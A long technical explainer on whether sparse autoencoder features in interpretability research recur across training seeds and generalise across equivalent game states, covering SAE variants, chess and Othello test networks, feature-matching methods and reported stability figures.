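# Whether sparse autoencoder features generalise across training runs and across similar game states

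## What would it mean for a sparse autoencoder feature to generalise?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct another network's internal activity from a few active parts at a time. Researchers call these parts features and hope that each one stands for a single thing the other network represents, such as Arabic script or a knight on a particular square. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals, researchers use features to explain a model's outputs, watch for particular content inside it and steer its behaviour. These uses assume that a feature will hold up beyond the data and training run in which it was first found. "Hold up" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

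### Why not just read the neurons?

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. The network has one such vector for each token, a unit of input such as a piece of a word, a character or a move in a game. If the vector has 512 entries, the network's state at that token is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

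Interpreting a layer one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. This works as long as only a few of those things are present at once.

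Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without it. In their example, the data contain four equally common, mutually exclusive patterns, each followed by a different token, and the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the average prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training pushes the neuron towards firing for two patterns.

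### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE looks for the directions instead. Write $x$ for an activation vector with $n$ entries. The encoder turns it into a list of $m$ feature strengths, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of the sparse code $f(x)$ can be exactly zero. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the decoder vector $d_i$, the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Together, the columns make up the dictionary. For scale, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 features on 512-dimensional activations from networks that play board games (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*).

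Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a sparser code. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active features (the L0 norm), but that count has no useful gradient for training, so the L1 penalty uses the sum instead.

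With this substitute, an SAE could lower its penalty without becoming sparser by making all its strengths tiny and its decoder vectors long, so training usually holds every decoder vector at length one. The penalty also causes shrinkage, where the SAE underestimates feature strengths, and this is harder to avoid. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a single feature whose true strength is 1, taking $\lambda = 1$. The SAE then minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so it rebuilds half of the signal although a perfect reconstruction was available.

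The main variants differ in how they get sparsity:

- **ReLU with L1** is the baseline above. It is simple, and it shrinks.
- **Gated** SAEs compute separately which features are active and how strong they are, and apply the L1 penalty only to the choice of which.
- **TopK** SAEs keep the $k$ largest encoder outputs and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this design for an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.
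- **JumpReLU** SAEs give each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$, output zero below it and leave larger values alone. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train them on the L0 count itself, using an approximate gradient.

A Gated SAE whose two encoder parts share their directions is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE, so the list is less varied than it looks. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues also tried a penalty of the form $\sum_i f_i^p$, lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training to bring the penalty closer to a count of the active features.

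These losses reward only good reconstructions from few features. No term ties a feature to one that another run learned, or rewards it for firing on every knight rather than on a convenient subset of knights. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee that features generalise, and whether they do is an empirical question.

### Two networks with an answer key

Nobody can list every passage of ordinary text on which a "harmful request" feature should fire. In a board game, however, a short program can compute the true position after any sequence of moves, and from that any yes-or-no fact about the position. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues call such a fact, for example "there is a knight on f3", a board state property. Researchers have mainly used two networks for these tests.

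*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a network trained to predict the next move in games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line between two of their own. The network has 8 layers, a 512-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation does not explain this accuracy, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when they removed every training game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, about a quarter of the game tree.

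Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained ChessGPT, which has the same architecture, on 16 million human games from the Lichess website. The model reads a game as text, one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 ..."), and 99.6% of its moves are legal.

Both networks receive only the moves, not the board, which makes them a stricter test than they may seem. The characters "Nf3" appear in the text when a knight moves to f3, so a feature can fire on them without any model of the board. Twenty moves later, the knight may still be there or an opponent may have captured it, and the text at that point doesn't directly show which. The colour of an Othello disc is even harder to track, since one later move can flip a disc that has stood for most of the game.

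### Probes as a yardstick

Before concluding that an SAE has missed a property, researchers need to check that the activations contain it. The standard tool is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A probe is a linear classifier, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, that researchers train with the right answers as labels, whereas they train an SAE without labels.

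Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each Othello square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, while a probe with one extra nonlinear layer had an error as low as 1.7%. This suggested that the network stored the board nonlinearly. But in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, and linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy. SAE features can be misjudged in the same way. A feature that perfectly tracks "my disc on d3" would look useless if graded against the label "black disc on d3".

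A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by adding a probe's direction to the activations to change a disc's owner. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later reported in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven different language models trained on Othello also learn the board layout.

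Karvonen's linear probes on the 8-layer ChessGPT sorted squares into 13 classes (empty, or one of twelve pieces) with 99.1% accuracy. The network therefore represents the board linearly, so an SAE's failure to recover the board can't be explained by the network lacking that information. The best SAE features fall well short of the probes.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy flatters everybody in this setting. Probes on a ChessGPT with random, untrained weights still scored 75.0%, presumably because so many squares are empty or easy to guess. Three other scores are more informative. Let $TP$ be the number of times that a feature fires and the property is true, $FP$ the number of times that it fires wrongly, and $FN$ the number of true cases on which it stays silent:

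$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 positions have the property, and a feature fires on 100 positions, 98 of which have it. Its precision is 0.98 and its accuracy is about 96%, but its recall is only 98/500, or about 0.20, and its F1 is 0.33. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other.

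A feature can be active at different strengths, so researchers have to choose the strength at which it counts as firing. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues try ten thresholds, from 0 to 0.9 of the feature's maximum strength. Raising the threshold increases precision but normally lowers recall. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, and Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which it was active at all. The share was 25% among its weakest activations and 98% above a strength of 5.

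(Gao and colleagues use the same words in the opposite direction. They write a text pattern to describe a feature and then measure how well the pattern predicts the feature's firing, so their precision and recall grade the description.)

### Five things that "generalise" can mean

Suppose that somebody has trained an SAE on ChessGPT and labelled one of its features "knight on f3".

In one sense, a feature generalises if it recurs in another SAE. To test this, researchers train a second SAE on the same network's activations, changing only the seed that sets the SAE's random starting weights, and look for a close counterpart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures the probability that a feature reappears in an independently trained SAE. This probability is often low. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found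 that only 30% of features were shared across seeds for one large SAE on the language model Llama 3 8B.

A stronger claim is that the feature recurs when the network itself is retrained. This is hard to test cleanly because a retrained ChessGPT has different activations and needs its own SAE, so the feature's absence could be due to either the network or the SAE.

The remaining claims concern a single SAE and its inputs. The weakest is that the feature fires whenever a knight stands on f3 in games the SAE was not trained on, which is ordinary recall on held-out data.

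Generalising could also mean that the feature fires whenever the same game state arises, whatever moves led to it. The openings 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Nc3 Nc6 and 1.Nc3 Nc6 2.Nf3 Nf6 lead to the same position with the same player to move. ChessGPT receives a different string in each case, so its activation vectors may differ too. A feature that tracks the board should respond the same way to both strings, but one that tracks recent text might not.

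Finally, the feature might keep working out of distribution, on inputs unlike the training data of the network, the SAE or both. Chess games made of random moves are out of distribution for ChessGPT, which learned from human play, and for any SAE trained on human play. If the feature fails on these games, the failure could start in the network. Endgames are in distribution for ChessGPT but would be out of distribution for an SAE trained only on openings. If the feature fails there, the SAE is more likely to be at fault, and a probe trained only on openings would not be a fair benchmark either.

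### A feature can recur every time and still miss most cases

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues report that many SAE features detect configurations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. If this feature appeared in every SAE trained on ChessGPT and was labelled "knight on f3", its precision for that label would be perfect. But if only 40% of the positions with a knight on f3 also had the pawn on e4, its recall would be 0.4 and its F1 would be 0.57. Finding the same feature in SAEs trained from a hundred more seeds would not change its recall.

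The Arabic feature is a milder case. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different seed, trained an SAE on it, and found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's, which is good evidence of recurrence. But the original feature did not fire on examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another Arabic feature fired on exactly those examples.

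Gaps like this can be systematic. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies a toy model in which concept B occurs only when concept A does, as "pig" implies "mammal". One SAE feature learned the direction of A exactly but fired only when B was absent. The feature for B had absorbed A's direction, so it represented both concepts when they occurred together. Using one active feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, and the paper proves that the loss goes down in this setting. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes how the result might look in a language model, with a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the right tokens and misses an arbitrary 5%. If the gap lowers the loss, a run with a second seed may well learn the same gap, and agreement between runs would then not show that the feature has high recall.

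A clear pattern in the examples on which a feature fires doesn't establish that the feature generalises, either. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those on which a feature fired, then checked whether the feature fired on the new texts too. Of 1,347 language-model features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, only 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts. The test excluded rare features and many that need a long stretch of context, so this figure may not apply to them.

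The reverse can also happen. One SAE might have a feature with perfect recall for "knight on f3", while another has two narrower features, one for "knight on f3 with a pawn on e4" and one for "knight on f3 without a pawn on e4". Both SAEs capture the same fact, but the first SAE's feature may have no close counterpart in the second.

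## How can we tell that two training runs found the same feature?

Whether a "knight on f3" feature in one SAE has a counterpart in another depends on how we define a counterpart. Most studies pair each feature with one that has a similar direction in the other SAE, and call it shared if the two vectors are close enough. This takes little compute and needs no inputs, but it reveals little about when the two features fire.

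### Feature numbers carry no information

The training objective doesn't favour any particular order of features, so feature 17 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 17 in another. If we swap features 17 and 40 in a trained SAE by exchanging their rows of $W_e$, their entries in $b_e$ and their columns of $W_d$, the SAE still reconstructs every activation vector from the same directions at the same strengths, and its loss is unchanged. Paulo and Belrose therefore require a matching method to recognise that an SAE and a shuffled copy of it have the same features.

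The lengths of the vectors are arbitrary as well. Doubling a ReLU feature's encoder weights and bias while halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore use cosine similarity, which ignores length:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature has a decoder vector and an encoder vector to compare. The encoder vector is the feature's row of $W_e$ and determines which activations the feature responds to. Paulo and Belrose start training with the two vectors equal, but they can become different during training.

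Comparing directions makes sense only if both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same network, so that entry 40 of a vector refers to the same neuron in both. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares different networks, which requires another way to pair features.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

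The simplest rule matches each feature in SAE A to its nearest neighbour in SAE B, the feature with the highest cosine similarity. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used this rule to compare SAEs for the language model GPT-2 small. The rule is fast, but several features in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B.

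One-to-one matching rules this out. If $C_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between feature $i$ of A and feature $j$ of B, the method looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{i,\pi(i)}$$

Two dictionaries of $m$ features can be paired in $m!$ ways, far too many to try. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows with $m^3$. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that matching two dictionaries of 65,536 features took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

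An invented example with three features per SAE shows how the rules can disagree:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

A feature counts as shared if its partner has a similarity of at least 0.7. The nearest-neighbour rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1 (0.95 and 0.80) and A3 with B3 (0.75), so all three features of A are shared.

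The best one-to-one pairing is A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3, with a total of 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.75 = 2.00. Giving B1 to A2 instead would leave A1 with B2, for a total of 1.75. A2 is therefore paired at 0.30 and counts as an orphan, which leaves two shared features.

The nearest-neighbour count also depends on which run it starts from. Going from B to A, B2's closest match is A2, with a similarity of only 0.30, so only two of B's three features count as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) deals with this by averaging its nearest-neighbour similarity over both directions.

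Neither count is wrong. If B1 is a broad "knight on f3" feature that SAE A has split into A1 and A2, the nearest-neighbour rule shows that SAE B contains something close to A2, while one-to-one matching shows that SAE B doesn't separate A2 from A1.

Such collisions seem to be rare in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared the sets of features that the two rules matched and found an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. Paulo and Belrose also found that most features got the same partner under both rules, and that switching rules barely changed the proportion of features that counted as shared. Both results come from SAEs on language models.

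### Where the 0.7 comes from

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, two random directions usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Even among 16,384 random directions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14.

But 0.7 is also a loose match. Two vectors with that cosine similarity are about 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other keeps only 49% of its squared length ($0.7^2$).

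The main argument for a cut-off somewhere in this region is that similarities tend to fall into two groups. When Paulo and Belrose matched two 32,768-feature SAEs on the language model Pythia 160M, they found one cluster of close pairs and another of poor ones. Among their examples, a pair at 0.75 consisted of two features for percent signs. At 0.44, the partner of a feature for abbreviations in legal citations was a feature for punctuation. (They picked the low-similarity examples to show a well-explained feature beside a poorly explained one, so these pairs aren't typical.)

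Song and colleagues tested the link between direction and meaning more systematically. They had a language model describe the features in each matched pair, then rate how similar the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.71 for pairs with cosine similarities of about 0.07 to 0.11, and 8.28 for pairs between 0.58 and 1. This supports the use of cosine similarity, but the top group is too broad to support a cutoff of 0.7 in particular, because it contains most of the pairs and combines matches at 0.6 with matches at 0.99.

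The choice of threshold affects the size of a result more than its direction. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a stricter threshold lowered the share of stable features for every type of SAE but did not change the ranking of the types. Some studies report results at several thresholds, such as *PhysSAE* (2026), which uses 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for networks that solve physics equations.

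Song and colleagues avoid the threshold altogether. Their score, PW-MCC, is the average similarity over the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ are the decoder vectors of a matched pair. The example above scores 2.00/3, or 0.67. An average score of 0.8 could mean that every feature has a partner at 0.8, or that 80% have a perfect partner and 20% have none, so it isn't comparable with a percentage of shared features.

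The absolute value is also an odd choice for SAEs because it treats two opposite directions as a perfect match. Feature strengths are never negative, so a feature with decoder vector $d$ can't replace one with $-d$.

Any average stability score also needs a baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares each score with that of random dictionaries. In runs with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of the decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

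### Shared features and reappearance probability

Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature $i$ is shared if both runs give it the same partner $j$ and both similarities are at least 0.7:

$$\pi_{\text{enc}}(i) = \pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(e_i, e'_j) \ge 0.7, \qquad \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge 0.7$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, and the prime marks the second SAE. All other features are orphans. The double condition is deliberately conservative. When the two matchings give a feature different partners, the similarities are usually low anyway.

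This definition is relative to one pair of training runs. A feature that turns up in 80% of runs will still look like an orphan in one comparison out of five. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* instead estimates a reappearance probability for each feature. The method trains $N + 1$ SAEs that differ only in their seeds, picks one as the anchor (number 0), and counts how many of the others contain a close counterpart:

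$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge \theta \Big\}$$

The term in braces is 1 if SAE $k$ has at least one feature whose decoder vector is close enough to that of anchor feature $i$, and 0 otherwise. The threshold for closeness, $\theta$, is normally 0.7. In the main experiment $N$ is 95, so a feature with a counterpart in 76 of the other SAEs would have $\hat{p}_i = 0.80$, with a standard error of about 0.04. The paper calls features stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is 0.95 or above and unstable if it is 0.05 or below.

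Reappearance probability is the more lenient of the two definitions for any given pair of SAEs, because it uses nearest neighbours and ignores the encoder. A feature can reappear by this measure and still be an orphan by Paulo and Belrose's definition.

Both studies also train every SAE on the same data in the same order and vary only the starting weights. Their figures therefore don't show whether SAEs trained on different text would learn the same features.

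### What a match in direction leaves open

Two features can have the same decoder vector and still fire on different inputs, because the decoder vector only determines what a feature adds when it fires. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) shows this with a sanity check on SAEs for vision networks. Li copied each SAE and moved the encoder vectors and biases to other features while keeping the decoder vectors in place, so every feature had a partner in the copy with a decoder similarity of exactly 1. Li tested 640 pairs and found none in which removing the partner had nearly the same effect on the network as removing the original.

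Comparing encoder vectors as well would catch this case, but features with matching vectors can still fire on different positions. In a ReLU SAE, a feature fires when its encoder vector's response to the input is large enough to overcome its bias. Two features with identical encoder and decoder vectors but different biases would match perfectly on every measure described so far. Yet one might fire on nearly all positions with a knight on f3, and the other only on those where the network represents the knight most strongly. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature fires also depends on how strongly all the other features respond.

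Matched features in real SAEs can have similar directions but much less similar activity. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) retrained a dictionary from five seeds on a network that predicts hospital mortality. Matched features had an average decoder similarity of 0.735, against 0.029 for a random baseline. Their activation energies, which measure how active the features were, had a correlation of only 0.361, against 0.083 for the baseline.

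### Comparing what features do

The direct remedy is to run both SAEs on the same inputs and correlate how strongly their features fire. Bricken and colleagues did this for their Arabic features. The method also works across networks because it doesn't need a shared set of neurons. However, it needs enough data for rare features to fire, and its result depends on the inputs. In chess openings, "the white king is on e1" and "White may still castle" are almost always true together, so features for the two would be highly correlated. A test set with more endgames would separate them.

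Another approach describes each feature by the inputs that activate it most. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) collects the 500 activation vectors on which a feature is strongest, then measures how far one feature's collection would have to move to turn into another's. The paper uses this to match features across layers of a language model rather than across seeds. The method excludes weak activations, where a feature's mistakes tend to be.

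A stricter test is to ablate a feature, meaning to remove its contribution from the activations and run the rest of the network. Li did this with features from SAEs trained on two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and then did the same with each feature's partner from another seed. If $\delta$ is the change in the network's output from the original ablation and $\delta'$ the change from the partner's, the error is

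$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over a set of held-out images. A pair passes if $\epsilon \le 0.25$, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the original effect.

Li tested 2,560 one-to-one pairs in each of three settings, and between 12% and 70% passed. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7, but some pairs that met this condition still failed. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, the sixth layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that met it failed. In the setting with the highest, 226 of 2,016 failed.

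Some algebra explains why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. Li also compares what two features add at the SAE's own layer, before the rest of the network runs. For decoder vectors of length one, the error there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder similarity, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the two features' strengths across all inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The smallest possible value, at $r = c\rho$, is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. With $c = 0.7$, the error is therefore at least 0.51, even if the two features always fire together. Getting it down to 0.25 takes $c\rho \ge 0.87$. This agrees with the thresholds that Li fitted to a separate set of pairs, which were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

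Those two thresholds wrongly predicted the ablation test result for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Predictions from the error at the layer were wrong for only 23 to 34. Li added that comparison after seeing the main results, but the layer-based predictions were also more accurate on new images and on a new sample of features. Researchers can therefore screen most pairs without running the rest of the network, although one pair looked fine at the layer (0.178) and clearly failed at the output (0.451).

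A feature could fail one-to-one ablation only because the second SAE has split it into several. Li tested this by fitting a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features to each original. In each setting, 544 to 2,048 pairs had at least one similarity of 0.7 or less, and at most 11 of them passed when the combination was used. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures in these SAEs. Up to 552 of their 6,144 features were active at a time, which is unusually many, and sparser SAEs on language models or board-game networks might behave differently.

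For language models, the closest equivalent may be *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous paper under review in 2026. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the anonymous paper compares matching methods, including cosine similarity and optimal transport, by their results on ablation and substitution tests. A substitution test replaces the original feature with its match and checks whether the network behaves the same.

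### The Gemma Scope trap

All of these methods assume that the two SAEs started from different random weights. That may not be true of Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

Giving two SAEs of the same size identical initial weights can inflate the agreement between them. Each feature then starts out the same in both, so any feature that changes little during training will closely match its counterpart, whatever the network represents.

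A 2024 paper by Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the SAEs sharing a seed. The size of this effect is unclear, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and some agreement would be expected anyway. Retraining one of the SAEs from a new seed and repeating the match would measure it.

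## How many features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained?

In published results for language models, the share of features that reappear mostly lies between 30% and 94%. The low end comes from Paulo and Belrose, who trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. The two SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of text with different random seeds, and they shared 42% of their features.

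A feature might lack a counterpart in one other run by chance. To check this, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each other run, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would have stayed unmatched. About three in five of the features that lack a counterpart in one other run lack one in all eight, so most are not the result of bad luck in a single comparison.

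The share of features found in only one SAE fell more and more slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. Together, the nine SAEs contain roughly 100,000 such features.

### Many features almost always return

Nine runs are too few to estimate how often a particular feature reappears. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75.

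Few features reappeared at close to that average rate. In the paper's comparison of SAE types, 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Its comparison of layers gives 45% and 8% for what looks like the same setting. That leaves 38% of the features between the two cut-offs in the first comparison and 47% in the second. For the overall average to be 0.75, those features must reappear in roughly 60% to 70% of runs on average.

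This pattern depends on the network having been trained. When the same researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable.

### Why 30%, 42% and 75% can all be right

An average reappearance probability of 0.75 means that a typical pair of SAEs has close counterparts for 75% of the features, so the three figures are in the same units. They come from different experiments:

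| Source | Network | Activations | Features per SAE | Vectors that must match | Share that reappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | MLP | 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | MLP | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | residual stream | 16,384 | decoder only | 75% |

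The matching rules push the figures apart, because the one behind the 75% ignores the encoder vectors and is easier to pass.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also covers a version of Pythia 160M, which allows a closer comparison. With 32,768 features, between 53% and 57% were stable, depending on the layer. Since stable features return in at least 95% of runs, the average probability of reappearing must be at least 50% to 54%. That is still above the other study's 42%, even though the dictionaries were the same size and the networks almost the same. The looser rule probably explains much of the remaining gap, but it may not explain all of it, because one study used activations from the MLP and the other used the residual stream.

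The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from the same strict rule as the 42% figure, but the autoencoder had four times as many features and the network was much larger.

### ReLU SAEs are more repeatable

Before 2025, the evidence pointed to much higher agreement. Braun and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small learned similar features from different seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared ReLU SAEs of equal size on the same network and found that 94% of features had a counterpart with decoder similarity above 0.7.

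Paulo and Belrose suggest that their results differ from the earlier ones because the earlier SAEs had fewer features and used ReLU instead of TopK. The first reason looks weak, because both earlier studies included dictionaries larger than the 32,768 features that gave 42%. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 features, though only about 26,000 still fired after training in the SAE they analysed most closely. Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

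The type of SAE is a better explanation. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds in ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, while TopK SAEs depended more on the seed even at the same sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares SAEs trained on the same network and layer with the same dictionary size. In the table below, explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

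| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

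(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$. BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens at once, scored almost exactly like TopK.)

The ReLU SAEs are more stable but reconstruct less accurately. With 91 active features, they explain slightly less variance than a TopK SAE does with 32. But SAEs that reconstruct equally well can differ in stability. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variance as TopK with 80, and it has about a third as many unstable features.

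The reports that over 90% of features reappear were correct for an older kind of SAE under a lenient matching rule, but researchers who have since moved to TopK SAEs can't assume the same figure applies.

### More active features, less agreement

Raising $k$ in TopK SAEs lowers agreement. Paulo and Belrose observed this on Pythia 160M, and the table shows the same effect on GPT-2, where the stable share drops from 61.9% to 49.9% as $k$ rises from 32 to 80.

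Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested much larger values of $k$ in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each value of $k$. They called a feature stable if it had a close match in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens of training, about 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but only 3.4% at $k = 256$.

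(Their test is easier to pass than a 95% cut-off. A feature that returns in 80% of runs has a 64% chance of turning up in both of two others, so the 64% here isn't directly comparable with the 52% on GPT-2.)

Something clearly went wrong at $k = 256$, where the SAE could use half as many features as the activation vector has entries. Only 21% of the features fired at least 100 times on a test set of 1.31 million tokens. A feature that almost never fires gets little training, so I would expect it to differ from run to run. But inactivity doesn't fully explain the instability, since only about 16% of the features that met this threshold were stable.

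### Training longer helps, up to a point

Low agreement can be a sign that researchers stopped training too early. For Lim and colleagues' SAEs with $k = 64$, only 15% of the features they could classify were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. The 76% figure is above 64% because they left out features that rarely fired and those that matched in just one of the two other runs. At $k = 256$, more training made almost no difference.

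*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* extended training on GPT-2 to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell early, then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising more and more slowly. Extra training therefore seems to move features of intermediate stability into the stable group, while a small group still changes with every seed.

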